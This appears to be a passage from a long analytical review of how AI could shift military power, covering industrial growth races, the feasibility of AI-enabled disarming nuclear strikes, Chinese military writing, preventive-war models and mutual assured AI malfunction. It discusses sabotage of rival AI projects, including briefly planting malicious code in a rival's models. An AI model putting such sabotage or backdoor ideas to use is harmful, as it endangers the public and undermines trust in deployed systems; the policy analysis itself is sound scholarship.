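Commercial tonnage exaggerates China's shipbuilding lead over the United States, because American yards mostly build warships. But it shows how many docks and shipbuilders China could turn to military work. The gap in drone production is also wide. In November 2025, the US Army secretary, Dan Driscoll, told Reuters that the army was buying about 50,000 drones a year. He thought China could probably make more than twice Ukraine's output of roughly four million.

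The faster factories can multiply, the more a lead in AI models matters. Chinese models trail American ones by an average of seven months on Epoch AI's index. Suppose American AI can run factories seven months before Chinese AI can. If output then doubles every year, the head start multiplies American output by 1.5, which would leave China slightly ahead because its manufacturing is already 1.7 times as large. If output doubles every six months, the head start multiplies American output by 2.2, and the United States would overtake China.

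Davidson and colleagues expect growth based on software alone to concentrate power in the United States, perhaps in one company. They think growth that depends on physical production would spread power more widely and might favour China and the Gulf states, which can expand industry quickly and regulate it less. *When will AI transform the physical world?*, a podcast from Forethought, where Davidson and MacAskill work, discusses whether authoritarian states could lose the race to AGI but still come to dominate industry.

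### Outgrowing the rest of the world

To gain a decisive strategic advantage through output, a country would have to outgrow all its rivals together. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) examines how this could happen if growth speeds up as an economy gets larger. Starting from output *Y*₀, and with *k* as a constant, output after time *t* is

*Y*(*t*) = *Y*₀ / (1 − *kY*₀*t*)

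If A starts out twice as large as B, A's output will be 11 times B's by the time A has grown tenfold. A could become overwhelmingly larger with no advantage except its size.

Trade weakens this argument, because smaller countries that trade with each other grow like a single large economy. A country could then outgrow the rest only if it had more than half of world output. The United States has about a quarter, though it and its allies together already have more than half. Forethought thinks AI could raise the American share to about 70 per cent, by analogy with Britain, whose share of the world economy grew eightfold during the Industrial Revolution.

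Forethought finds a stronger objection in the possibility that other countries would copy the technology. They can take apart a robot they have bought, and American AI companies would want to sell their services abroad. If an American system taught German workers to build robots in German factories, the next generation built by those robots would also be in Germany. Forethought concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the world, but only if it made a determined effort to stop its technology from spreading. It considers an American-led coalition that restricts authoritarian states' access to AI the most likely way for this to happen.

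A reader commenting on *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* argues that secrets would be much easier to keep once AI did the research, since spies would have no human researchers to recruit. The reader thinks even a small nation could outgrow everyone else if it had a long enough head start and nobody attacked or embargoed it. It would be hard to count on several years without an attack or embargo, especially for a small country that had to import its machinery and minerals.

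### Why rivals would have more time

A country that wanted to multiply its arms production would need new mines, power stations and factories. Satellites can photograph these, and foreign suppliers would notice the orders for machinery. Tesla built its Shanghai factory in 168 days, close to the best current practice, but most factories take one to two years. If energy output needs at least two years to double, rivals would probably see the expansion long before it gave the leader overwhelming force. Advances in AI models are harder to spot, because a company can train a powerful model in a data centre it already has, and outsiders may not learn what the model can do until the company releases it.

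A slow industrial build-up is easier to oppose than a sudden advance in software because rivals have time to copy the technology, withhold materials or build up their own forces. They could also attack the new factories, a possibility Forethought deliberately leaves out of its analysis. Rivals could still misjudge the purpose of the build-up, because factories that make robots for farms and hospitals can also make them for an army, and a satellite image may not show which the owner intends.

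Rivals would have less time to respond if a large advance in software came first. In one scenario that Davidson and colleagues find fairly plausible, AI improves so much within months that it finds much faster ways to build chips and factories. Rivals could still see construction, but by the time it began, the leader might already know how to finish in months what used to take years.

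## Whether AI could defeat a nuclear deterrent

A state that outproduced all its rivals and could break into any of their networks would still have to fear their nuclear weapons. To remove that threat from even one rival, it would have to destroy nearly all of the rival's silos, missile trucks and submarines, disrupt its command system so that nobody ordered a launch in time, and shoot down any surviving missiles that were launched. AI could help with each of these tasks, but the attacker would have to do them all on the same day, without a rehearsal, and could lose several cities if it made a few mistakes.

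### What an attacker would have to destroy

China is the usual test case, because it is America's main rival in AI and has far fewer nuclear weapons than the United States or Russia. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) estimates that it has about 620 warheads. All but 19 of them belong to these forces:

| Chinese force | Launchers | Warheads |
|---|---|---|
| Long-range missiles in silos | 343 | 221 |
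| Long-range missiles on trucks | 132 | 188 |
| Intermediate-range missiles on trucks | 300 | 100 |
| Submarine missiles | 72, on six submarines | 72 |
| Bombers | 20 | 20 |

If a strike destroyed 95 per cent of China's 620 warheads, 31 would remain. China might not be able to fire all of them, since each would need a working missile and an order to launch. The Bulletin estimates that China normally keeps most of its warheads in storage and may have only about 34 mounted on missiles, though it calls this estimate very uncertain.

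China's newest 320 silos have only about 150 warheads between them. Unless the attacker knows which silos are loaded, it would have to target all 320 and use many of its warheads on empty ones.

### How reliable each strike must be

If each strike destroys its launcher with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of destroying all *n* launchers is *pⁿ*. With 100 launchers and a 99 per cent success rate per strike, the chance is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. Raising that to 90 per cent would require each strike to succeed about 99.9 per cent of the time.

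| Chance of destroying each launcher | None of 10 survives | None of 100 survives | None of 475 survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 0.6% | practically 0% |
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.8% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 62% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 95% |

The last column uses the number of China's long-range launchers on land.

An attacker can improve its odds by aiming several weapons at each target. If one weapon has a 90 per cent chance of destroying its target, two have a 99 per cent chance and three have a 99.9 per cent chance. But three warheads for each of China's 343 silos come to 1,029, more than half of the roughly 1,800 that the United States deploys, according to Clubic's *La dissuasion nucléaire chinoise face à l'IA américaine*. The United States would also want to keep enough warheads in reserve to deter Russia.

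Failures often have a common cause, which can make complete success much more likely than a formula that treats each strike as independent implies. Suppose an attack has a 90 per cent chance of achieving surprise, and each strike works 99.9 per cent of the time if it does. If the victim learns of the attack early and moves its launchers, each strike works only half the time. The average success rate is then about 95 per cent, and the formula would give only a 0.5 per cent chance of destroying all 100 launchers. The true chance is 81 per cent, because most of the failures occur in the 10 per cent of cases where the attack is detected early. In those cases, though, about 50 launchers survive.

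Shared failures can also limit an attacker's chance of success. If every missile runs the same guidance software, and that software has a 5 per cent chance of containing a fatal error, the attack has at most a 95 per cent chance of succeeding, however many missiles the attacker aims at each silo. The defender's forces can share weaknesses too. If all its submarines make the same faint noise, a rival that learns to recognise it could find the whole fleet.

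An attacker can measure ordinary failures by test-firing its missiles, but it has no comparable way to measure the chance of a shared failure, because only a war would fully test the plan. An AI system could simulate the attack millions of times, but the simulations would contain the same wrong assumptions as the plan.

### Silos and trucks

Silos don't move, and satellites have photographed them, so an attacker needs accuracy more than intelligence about their location. Pimpale describes a secret 1983 American study which found that, under generous assumptions, the accurate new MX missile might allow the United States to destroy all 1,398 Soviet silos. The political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argued in 2017 that better accuracy had weakened the protection that hardening gives silos, and that better sensors were weakening concealment. Silos were therefore already the most vulnerable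 part of an arsenal before today's AI.

AI could make accurate weapons cheaper to develop and help guide them well enough that a much smaller warhead would destroy a silo. Pimpale thinks this might reduce civilian deaths from millions to tens of thousands, which would make a strike easier for a leader to contemplate but no more likely to work. The defender can respond by building more silos or firing its missiles before the attacker's warheads land.

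Missiles on trucks are easier to destroy but harder to find. Suppose a launcher drives at 60 kilometres an hour. Ten minutes after a satellite last detected it, the launcher could be anywhere in an area of about 314 square kilometres, and after 30 minutes, about 2,800. If one warhead destroys any truck within five kilometres, the attacker needs at least four warheads to cover the smaller area and 36 to cover the larger. Roads and terrain would narrow the search, but the number of warheads needed still rises steeply with delay.

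AI shortens the delay because software can search radar and camera images as they arrive and predict where a crew is likely to drive. Pimpale expects that large satellite networks with AI image analysis will be able to find most launchers even after the defender has dispersed them, but he adds that the defender could build tunnels and decoys fairly quickly. Decoys work better against an attacker that takes occasional pictures than against one that can follow a launcher continuously from the moment it leaves its base. Gaps in satellite coverage therefore matter a great deal to both sides.

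The war with Iran gives some idea of how hard it is to find every launcher. Iran still launched large numbers of missiles, even though the United States controlled the air and used AI to help choose targets. A nuclear strike would use far more destructive weapons and come as a surprise, but it would have to succeed within minutes, whereas the campaign against Iran lasted weeks.

### Submarines and the undersea sensing example

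Pimpale considers missile submarines by far the hardest part of an arsenal to destroy. They are slow and fairly easy to sink, so their survival depends on staying hidden. He reviews several ways to find them, including sonar, undersea drones, and satellites carrying radar or lasers. AI could help with all of these by picking out faint signals from background noise. It could also direct a fleet of drones to follow a submarine once one of them had found it.

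A small submarine fleet gives an attacker few targets. To have a 90 per cent chance of sinking two submarines at sea, an attacker needs a 95 per cent chance of sinking each one. For six submarines it needs 98.3 per cent against each, well below the 99.9 per cent needed against each of 100 trucks. One breakthrough in detection could therefore do more damage to a small submarine force than to a large force of trucks. But if the attacker missed even one Chinese submarine, 12 missiles would survive.

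Pruet and colleagues, writing for OpenAI, illustrate such a breakthrough by imagining that AI makes undersea sensing advance ten times as fast from 2030. By 2040, after 100 years' worth of progress in ten, the science would reach a level otherwise expected in 2130. The last of America's twelve Columbia-class submarines would not yet have made its first deployment, but sensing would already be about 50 years ahead of the level otherwise expected at the submarine's planned retirement.

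Pruet and colleagues offer this as an illustration and don't predict whether or when it will happen. The tenfold pace is most open to doubt. Researchers have to test sensors at sea in different seasons and water conditions, and AI can't shorten the wait between seasons. A century of research may also run into physical limits, since a sensor can't detect a signal that has faded completely into the background. And a laboratory result is of little military use until somebody builds thousands of sensors and puts them in the ocean.

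The owner of the submarines can use AI as well. It could design quieter hulls and propellers, or drones that imitate a submarine's noise, though a submarine already at sea is harder to upgrade than the software used to find it. By the 1980s, according to Pimpale, the United States could detect and track almost all Soviet missile submarines. One side can therefore track the other's submarines for a time, even without AI, while the other side still has its missiles in silos and on trucks.

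### Command systems

Launchers that survive a first strike still need an order to fire. Missiles from submarines near the coast, or weapons already in orbit, could reach inland targets in under ten minutes. Pimpale estimates that leaders need at least 15 minutes to assess a warning and order a counterstrike. He suggests that an attacker could delay them further by killing senior leaders, breaking into warning systems, or making the attack look like someone else's.

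AI would contribute here mainly through cyberattacks. The Jamestown Foundation, an American research group, reports that Chinese analysts think AI-enabled attacks could make it easier for an adversary to find and exploit weaknesses in systems that support nuclear forces. No public test comes close to showing this. AI models have taken over simulated company networks, but those networks had no human defenders, and nuclear command systems use dedicated equipment that outsiders cannot practise on.

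States design these systems to survive damage. *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems* (Saalman, 2026) describes Chinese command posts that are underground, on vehicles and in aircraft. Saalman's sources think that in a nuclear war orders would probably go straight from the top military leadership to the launch units. A country can also give its orders in advance. British prime ministers write sealed letters telling submarine commanders what to do if an attack has destroyed the government.

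Disrupting command therefore gives the attacker time, which it must use to destroy the weapons. If B's submarine crews have sealed orders, an hour without contact from the capital does not disarm them and could even prompt them to open the orders.

### Intercepting what survives

Missile defence could make up for mistakes in the rest of a disarming strike, and Pimpale regards it as what makes such a strike viable. Existing defences are far too small. The United States has 44 interceptors, each with a 55 per cent chance of hitting its target. Against 31 incoming warheads, it could fire two at 13 of them and one at each of the other 18, and about 11 would get through.

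For a 90 per cent chance of stopping all 31, the United States would have to fire eight interceptors at each, or 248 in total. If each warhead came with nine decoys that the defence could not tell from the warhead, the total would rise to almost 2,500. Interceptors that worked 90 per cent of the time would cut that to 930. Software that could recognise the decoys would help more, because the defence could then ignore nine targets out of ten.

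Pimpale's solution is thousands of ground-based interceptors and about 100,000 more in orbit, which he thinks a superpower could afford if AI made military hardware much cheaper. Other countries would notice the launches needed to build a network of that size. He suggests that an attacker might disguise weapons in orbit as space data centres, but the attacker would have to keep the secret for years in an industry with thousands of employees and suppliers.

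A state defending its deterrent can also make interception harder by adding decoys, building missiles that manoeuvre, or delivering its warheads in some other way. China's Rocket Force, which controls most of the country's nuclear missiles, is studying how AI could help ballistic and hypersonic missiles get past defences, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire : l'armée chinoise craint que l'IA des États-Unis ne détruise ses missiles* (2026). Both sides would be using AI, but the state defending its deterrent needs only a few warheads to get through.

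### Peacetime and crisis

The strike Pimpale describes would be most feasible if it came without warning in peacetime. In peacetime, Russia and China keep their mobile launchers in garrisons and most of their submarines in port, where the attacker knows their positions. The attacker would have to find only the few submarines at sea, and hit everything else before anyone could respond. China's practice of storing its warheads away from its missiles would help the attacker, as long as the attacker also destroyed the storage sites or the roads leading out of them.

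In a crisis, the defender sends its missile trucks out and its submarines to sea, and mounts warheads on its missiles. This raises the number of targets with unknown positions from a handful to hundreds. A disarming strike is therefore harder in a crisis, when a leader has more reason to order one, than in peacetime.

Different assumptions about the adversary's posture also explain part of the disagreement among experts. James Fearon, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, rejects the idea that human-level AI would allow a reliable disarming strike on a "well-postured" nuclear adversary. Pimpale's best case assumes an adversary that is not well postured because it is at peace. China could move towards Fearon's case without new technology, by keeping more submarines at sea and more trucks on the road. This would cost more and increase the risk of an accident.

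### The case for erosion and the case against it

Aschenbrenner expects the most from AI. In his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, he imagines sensors that find the quietest submarines and swarms of tiny drones that cross borders undetected and sabotage nuclear forces. He thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be as decisive as the American-led coalition's advantage over Iraq in 1991. But Iraq had no nuclear weapons and could not destroy an American city in retaliation, so that war is evidence only about dominance below the nuclear level.

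Pimpale's scenario requires much less from the technology than Aschenbrenner's. Its AI systems are tireless engineers and programmers but need not be superintelligent, and its weapons rely on known technologies that are currently too expensive or too slow to build in sufficient numbers. This makes the scenario easier to assess, but also subject to ordinary procurement delays. Pimpale also accepts that the time people take to run experiments would eventually hold back research. He draws on a 2006 paper by Lieber and Press that set out how a disarming strike might be carried out, but notes that it made several optimistic assumptions.

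Pimpale estimates that the leader would need two to five years to build such a force after gaining a sufficient lead in AI. If the American lead over China stayed at about seven months, China would have AI equally good at engineering long before the American force was ready, and could use it to design countermeasures. Pimpale answers that the leader's better AI would let it respond to each countermeasure faster than the follower could produce the next one. That may be true of software, but a country can dig a tunnel or build a decoy truck faster than its rival can launch a new generation of satellites.

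Fearon argues that even powerful AI is unlikely to erode nuclear deterrence. He doubts any system could make a disarming strike reliable, because such a strike is very complex and impossible to test. The defender can use decoys, move its weapons at random, disconnect its computers from outside networks or find other ways to deliver a bomb. He concludes that even a state with huge economic and conventional military advantages could not safely invade a nuclear-armed peer.

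A supporter of the erosion argument could reply that the attacker may not need certainty. A leader who already expected a nuclear war might accept a 90 per cent chance of disarming the enemy. The stronger state could also reveal its new forces and demand concessions without firing, and Pimpale thinks the weaker state might then give in. But a public build-up gives the weaker state time to develop countermeasures, and a demand works only if that state believes the attack would succeed.

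In *Deterrence under Uncertainty* (2023), the RAND researcher Edward Geist reaches a conclusion similar to Fearon's by looking at intelligence. He argues that AI will help states deceive as well as search, so arsenals need not become transparent. His argument is strongest for trucks and submarines, because a convincing decoy costs much less than the real thing. Deception gives less protection to silos whose positions are already known, although the defender can still hide which of them contain armed missiles.

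Winter-Levy and Lalwani argue that an attacker would need near-perfect success against every part of an arsenal at once. A breakthrough against submarines would not be enough if 30 trucks carrying missiles escaped. Missile defence could weaken this argument by letting the attacker miss a few weapons, but the defence would have to work almost perfectly the first time it was fully used. Coates's doubts about decisive strategic advantage also apply. An attacker that disarmed China would still have to deal with Russia and, if it attacked a NATO member, with Britain and France.

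The argument that AI will not erode nuclear deterrence is better supported than the argument that it will, if the adversary is on alert. Its advantage is much smaller for a surprise attack on a small arsenal in peacetime, where it depends on a few submarines and on facts that governments keep secret. Nobody has publicly shown that AI can find those submarines, or that they will stay hidden for the roughly 40 years a navy expects to use them.

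### Why a partly threatened arsenal is dangerous

A first strike can be tempting in a crisis even if some of the enemy's warheads would survive it. Suppose country A could destroy 95 per cent of country B's 620 warheads and suspects that B is about to attack. If A waits and B attacks, up to 620 warheads hit A. If A strikes first, B retaliates with the remaining 31. Counting only the warheads that hit it, A does better by striking whenever it puts the chance of an attack above 31/620, or 5 per cent. If half of B's arsenal would survive a first strike, that threshold would be 50 per cent.

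The number of warheads is a crude measure of harm, because the first 31 would destroy the most valuable targets. If those 31 did 80 per cent as much damage as all 620, A would gain from striking first only if it thought an attack at least 80 per cent likely. A calm leader would probably reason this way. The danger is that an adviser in a crisis could truthfully say that a first strike would save millions of lives.

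B knows that A might reason like this, and it can protect itself by launching on warning, which means firing its missiles after sensors detect an attack but before any warheads land. Silos that would not survive a strike then still contribute to deterrence. But B may respond to an attack that isn't happening. Suppose one false alarm a year reaches B's leaders, and they have a one in a thousand chance of believing it. Over 20 years, the risk of an accidental nuclear war is 2 per cent. If a shorter decision time makes them ten times as likely to believe each alarm, the risk rises to 18 per cent.

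AI could make such mistakes less likely by checking one sensor against another, or more likely by adding errors of its own. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's *Impact of Military Artificial Intelligence on Nuclear Escalation Risk* warns that an AI system's unexplained recommendation can bias a decision-maker towards acting. It adds that AI can cause these problems even when it isn't connected to nuclear weapons. A conventional drone that can follow a missile launcher is enough to cause them.

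B could also let local commanders fire if they lose contact with the capital. An attack on B's leaders would then no longer prevent retaliation, so A would have less reason to attempt one. But more people could start a nuclear war, and a broken cable or a cyberattack with another aim could cut them off and leave them to decide alone whether to fire.

B's remaining choice is to build more weapons. If it increased its arsenal from 620 warheads to 1,000, a strike that destroyed 95 per cent would leave 50 instead of 31, but A could get back to 31 by destroying 96.9 per cent. A modest improvement in A's sensors could therefore cancel the benefit of 380 extra warheads, which suggests B should spend the money on hiding what it has. But extra warheads are easier to count and to show to a rival than good concealment is.

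Building more weapons also invites a response. Defence Industry Europe's *SIPRI says nuclear-armed states are expanding and modernising arsenals* reports that nuclear advocates in the United States want to deploy more warheads because of China's expansion. New START, the treaty that limited American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, expired in February 2026 without a successor. Each of B's precautions can thus weaken strategic stability, even if A could never have disarmed B. Fear of being disarmed may also lead B to consider a preventive war.

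### What Chinese researchers fear

Such fears are already common in Chinese military writing. Chris Buckley, the New York Times's chief China correspondent, reviewed more than 100 recent Chinese studies in an article published on 23 November 2026 (summarised in Stanciuc, 2026, *China’s military fears US AI could help find its nuclear missiles*). The Chinese researchers warn that AI could help American forces detect, track and strike China's missiles faster. Gerald Brown, a former State Department analyst, told the newspaper that Beijing expects AI to make it much harder for the missiles to survive.

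Two researchers at the Academy of Military Science in Beijing wrote that AI could shorten the American nuclear decision process from between 15 and 30 minutes to 90 seconds or less. This is a scenario, not a measurement of any American system, and it concerns how quickly Washington could decide, not whether it could find China's missiles. But a faster decision would give a missile truck less time to move after a satellite spotted it. At 60 kilometres an hour, the truck would cover 1.5 kilometres in 90 seconds, though it could keep driving while the weapon was in flight.

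La Nouvelle Tribune points out that the review reports fears and forecasts, and does not show that AI can already locate Chinese missiles, especially mobile or hidden ones. The review also contains no official statement from Beijing. Researchers at military institutes may have reasons to emphasise a threat, such as winning funding for their projects. But more than 100 studies are good evidence that the concern is widespread, and Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told the newspaper that the risks weigh heavily in China's calculations.

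Chinese experts disagree more than the review might suggest. Saalman's study for SIPRI finds some who worry that AI could weaken nuclear deterrence and intensify arms races, but also some who think it could have the opposite effect. A 2018 report from Tsinghua argued that better reconnaissance could give distrustful governments more credible information about each other, and that a country could preserve its ability to retaliate by strengthening its silos. In 2022, an academic at Dalian Maritime University suggested that AI could make early warning more reliable and help inspectors check compliance with arms treaties.

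Two Chinese military institutes warned in 2026 that AI in China's own systems could amplify false data and disrupt decisions all the way down the chain of command. An army that distrusted its AI would have good reason to keep its launch procedures slow, but it would also have reason to speed them up if it expected an American strike within minutes.

### How China's forces are changing

China's arsenal is growing quickly, and the Pentagon expects it to reach about 1,000 warheads by 2030. The Pentagon also found that China had probably loaded more than 100 missiles into its three new silo fields (Asia Times, 2025), while SIPRI says it had loaded hundreds by January 2026. A loaded missile may not have a warhead on it, so these counts are compatible with the Bulletin's estimate that China keeps most of its warheads in storage.

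China's nuclear expansion makes sense as a response to better American sensors and weapons, but fear of AI cannot be its only cause. China deployed the first missiles in the new silos in 2023, and it must have planned the silos years earlier. Silos are also an odd choice for a country worried mainly about hidden weapons being found. They make more sense for forcing an attacker to use up hundreds of warheads, or for launching missiles quickly on warning.

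On 6 July 2026, China also fired a missile from a submarine more than 7,200 kilometres into the Pacific. In *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026*, Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026) say they believe this was the first full-range test of the JL-2 missile. From waters near China, the JL-2 can reach Alaska and Hawaii but not the continental United States. The Pentagon estimates that China has already replaced it on deployed submarines with the longer-range JL-3. A longer range makes submarines safer from detection because they can threaten the same targets from waters that China's own ships and aircraft protect.

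The Pentagon says that China is pursuing an "early-warning counterstrike" capability, its term for a form of launch on warning. A Chinese government white paper of November 2025, quoted by Saalman, lists early warning and rapid response among the abilities China wants for its nuclear forces. It also repeats China's promise never to use nuclear weapons first. *Continuity and Change in China's Nuclear Posture* (2026), a study from the Center for Global Security Research, cautions that the worst-case forecasts of some American officials are possible but not necessarily the most likely.

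Launch on warning would be a large change for China. Brussels Signal's *States increasingly rely on nuclear weapons as instruments of national power* (2026) gives SIPRI's count of 2,100 to 2,200 warheads on high alert worldwide, nearly all of them American or Russian. If China adopted launch on warning, its missiles would be much harder to destroy in a surprise attack, and Pimpale's most feasible scenario would be much less appealing. American leaders would also have to worry about false alarms in a Chinese warning system with far less operating experience than their own.

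Governments have made some attempt to limit the danger. In 2024, Xi Jinping and Joe Biden agreed that people should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, but the New York Times reported that no official talks on AI's role in that decision followed. In Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, Donald Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin announced a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. The next day, the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that Trump and Xi had also agreed to keep people involved in major military decisions that use AI.

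These promises cover the order to launch but not the information used to make that decision. Philip Reiner of the Institute for Security and Technology told the New York Times that nobody is handing launch decisions to AI, but that AI will shape all the information leaders use to decide whether to launch. A president could keep full control of the decision and still have only a few minutes to find out whether an AI system's warning was true.

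## How fear of a rival's lead could cause war

A country that expects to be overpowered in five years has a reason to fight this year, while its chances are better. This may be true even if its rival has made no threats and both governments know a settlement would be better than war. Political scientists have worked out when such fears lead to fighting, and their reasoning applies to AI even if nobody ever builds a superintelligence, because it depends on what governments expect.

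### The commitment problem

War kills people and destroys property, so some division of whatever two states are disputing should leave both better off than fighting. James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) explains why they sometimes fail to agree on one. Governments have private information about their own strength and an incentive to bluff, so each may misjudge what the other would accept. Even with perfect information, they may face a commitment problem, in which a state cannot credibly promise to keep to a deal. A rising state can offer generous terms today, but no court will stop it from demanding better ones once it is stronger. Robert Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) shows that this problem is most dangerous when shifts in power are large and rapid.

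A model with two periods, now and later, shows when a declining state should fight. State A is rising and state B is declining. They are disputing something worth 1 to B now and *w* later, where *w* is larger the more B cares about the future. A would win a war with probability *p*₁ now and *p*₂ later. The winner keeps everything for good, and fighting costs B an amount *c*. If B fights now, it can expect

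(1 − *p*₁)(1 + *w*) − *c*

If B waits, the most A can offer is everything in the present period, which is worth 1. Later, A will settle for no less than it could expect to win by fighting, which leaves B with *w*(1 − *p*₂). B therefore fights if

(1 − *p*₁)(1 + *w*) − *c* > 1 + *w*(1 − *p*₂)

which simplifies to

*w*(*p*₂ − *p*₁) > *p*₁ + *c*

The left side is what B loses later if it lets its position weaken. The right side is what B gives up by fighting now, which is the extra share it could have had in peace plus the losses from the war.

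Suppose A's chance of winning is 50 per cent now and will be 95 per cent later, and *w* is 3. The left side is then 1.35. If war costs B 0.3, the right side is 0.8 and B fights. If war costs B 3, which equals the whole future value of the dispute, the right side is 3.5 and B does not fight. In most disputes, a nuclear war would cost B at least that much.

| A's later chance of winning | B fights if war would cost it less than |
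|---|---|
| 60% | never fights |
| 70% | 0.1 |
| 80% | 0.4 |
| 95% | 0.85 |
| 100% | 1 |

The model treats each state as a single decision-maker, leaves out allies, and assumes that a war settles the dispute permanently. It also assumes that both sides know exactly how far power will shift and that A will take nothing beyond what is in dispute. This last assumption matters most for AI, because a government may fear that a dominant rival would overthrow it. If B expects extra harm worth *H* from waiting, *H* is added to the left side. In the example, B would then fight even a war that cost it 3 if *H* were above 2.15. Nuclear weapons make preventive war much less attractive, but a government that expects to be destroyed anyway might still choose it.

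The speed of the shift matters as well as its size. Suppose A's chance of winning rises from 50 to 95 per cent in nine steps of five points. B can accept generous terms now and still fight next period at slightly worse odds. Waiting for one step loses B 3 × 0.05, or 0.15, which is much less than the extra share of 0.5 that it would give up by fighting at once. The same is true at every later step, so B never has a good reason to attack as it declines. If AI research sped up enough to compress those nine steps into one, B could have such a reason.

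### Mutual assured AI malfunction

Hendrycks and colleagues expect threatened states to turn to sabotage. They call the result mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, by analogy with mutual assured destruction. If one power tries to dominate the others through AI, its rivals disable the project, either by covertly spoiling its training runs or by physically attacking its data centres. Since every power can foresee this, none should try. The threat of sabotage is also supposed to restrain a state that might lose control of its own AI, because losing control would endanger its rivals too.

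Delaney breaks the argument into three claims, with the United States as the leader and China as the rival, and gives a probability for each:

1. China expects to lose its standing as a great power, or its ruling party expects to lose power, if the United States alone develops superintelligence (about 70 per cent).
2. If so, China attacks American AI projects and delays them by at least six months (about 60 per cent).
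3. If it does, the United States backs down to avoid a world war (about 60 per cent).

Multiplying these gives a 25 per cent chance that MAIM works as described. The same figures imply a 42 per cent chance that China carries out effective attacks, and a 17 per cent chance that China attacks effectively and the United States refuses to back down. A refusal would not necessarily mean war, since the United States might move its AI work underground instead. All these figures are guesses. The chance that MAIM works would fall to 15 per cent if each of Delaney's three estimates were 10 points lower, and rise to 39 per cent if each were 10 points higher. The claims also affect each other, because China is less likely to attack if it expects fierce retaliation.

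The first claim holds only if China sees the danger in time to react. It would not have time if American AI improved too quickly, but if that improvement were too slow, the United States might never gain a decisive lead. Delaney thinks an acceleration lasting months or years would probably give China time to respond. But influential people in China seem more sceptical than their American counterparts that today's language models can lead to superintelligence, so a sudden American success could still surprise them. Spies can also report what a laboratory has built more easily than they can predict how the technology will affect the balance of power.

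Delaney lists the attacks China could choose from, from mildest to most severe: cyberattacks, unattributed sabotage such as cutting a data centre's cables, assassinations of leading researchers, conventional missile strikes and nuclear strikes. The last step is to explode nuclear weapons high above the United States, which would wreck electronics across the continent. He thinks the milder attacks are much more likely.

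*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND paper, applies game theory to the race and also arrives at sabotage. Its simplest model is a Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player does better by acting selfishly, whatever the other does. Suppose the United States and China each gain 3 if they leave each other's AI alone and 1 if both sabotage. If only one sabotages, it gains 4 and the other gains nothing. Both then choose sabotage and get 1 instead of 3. In RAND's model, too, cooperation produces the most economic growth, but both sides choose sabotage. A Prisoner's Dilemma always ends this way when the players meet only once, so the result depends on whether governments really value being ahead enough to make the race a Prisoner's Dilemma.

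RAND's later models add destabilising "wonder weapons", repeated play and pre-emptive strikes. In repeated games generally, players may cooperate because each can punish the other later. A power that expects to become dominant has less to fear from later punishment, so it has less reason to cooperate.

### When to attack, and whether it would work

A MAIM threat depends on knowing when a rival has gone too far. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, the RAND researcher Michael Mazarr doubts that intelligence about a rival's AI would ever be reliable enough to justify starting a war. There is also no obvious point at which to attack, because the United States could make its training runs a little larger each time, so that no single increase seemed worth a crisis.

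Delaney reports the counterargument that a threat can work without a precise threshold. NATO has never specified what a Russian drone must do before a member shoots it down, but Russia would probably be bolder if it knew that nobody would shoot. China could also show where its limits were by starting with small attacks. This argument is convincing if both sides have time to interpret each other's actions, but weaker if AI is improving so fast that the leader could become dominant before China had moved beyond cyberattacks.

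The two writers also disagree about whether attacks would succeed. Mazarr says neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Delaney answers that AI computing is still concentrated in a few places, so it is fairly easy to sabotage. China might also plant malicious code in American models, or merely claim to have, and the American military might then be afraid to use them. Delaying an AI industry would be far easier than destroying all of it, and China might achieve a great deal that way, because a six-month delay would remove most of the seven-month lead that American models have had on Epoch AI's index. But China would have to repeat the attacks if the Americans moved their chips to protected sites and resumed work.

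Mazarr's most serious objection is that MAIM reverses the logic of nuclear deterrence. In the Cold War, each superpower could wait during a crisis because it could still retaliate after an attack. Under MAIM, a state that waits too long may lose the ability to sabotage its rival's project, because a rival that completes a superintelligence first could block the attempt. Each government would therefore study the other's research with an intensity "verging on paranoia", and a misread signal could start a war.

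### Reasons to doubt that a preventive war would happen

Experts disagree widely about how likely a preventive war over AI is. Patell and Guest place Hendrycks and colleagues at the high end of the range and Zachary Burdette and colleagues at the low end. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2025 RAND working paper by Burdette and Hiwot Demelash to support their own doubts about such a war.

For now, the main restraint is probably disbelief that AI will shift power so far. In the two-period example, B was certain that A's chance of winning would rise to 95 per cent. If the rise itself is uncertain, B has to multiply its expected loss of 1.35 by the probability that the rise will happen. Even if war costs just 0.3, B fights only if it thinks the rise is more than 59 per cent likely. A government that considers superintelligence science fiction would put the probability far lower.

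Mazarr expects AI to give governments less cause for alarm than the word "superintelligence" suggests. He thinks it will arrive in many small steps, unevenly across fields, and that new discoveries will take years to test and put into production. By his account, most reports on Chinese official thinking describe a gradual contest in which using AI widely matters as much as having the best AI model. If so, the version of the model with nine small steps is the relevant one. His forecast is less reassuring if AI research accelerates sharply, and he accepts that a single clear threshold could change both governments' views.

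Nuclear weapons are the other main restraint. Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, and the United States struck Iran's nuclear programme in 2025, but neither target could retaliate with nuclear weapons. A preventive attack on China or the United States would be far more dangerous. Even before the Soviet Union had a bomb in 1949, the United States did not attack it to preserve the American nuclear monopoly. But Rendall and colleagues point out that the United States accepted some risk of nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and they think a state might do so again to stop a rival from gaining a decisive strategic advantage.

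Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro, in *Known Unknowns* (2014), show that the danger also depends on whether a rival can see the shift coming. They treat most large shifts in power as resulting from deliberate military investment. If the investment is visible, the threat of a preventive war deters it and there is peace. If it is hidden, a state may be tempted to complete it before anyone notices. Its rivals know this and may attack on ambiguous evidence, as the United States did when it invaded Iraq in 2003. The more effective preventive wars are, the more likely states are to launch them against countries that are not arming.

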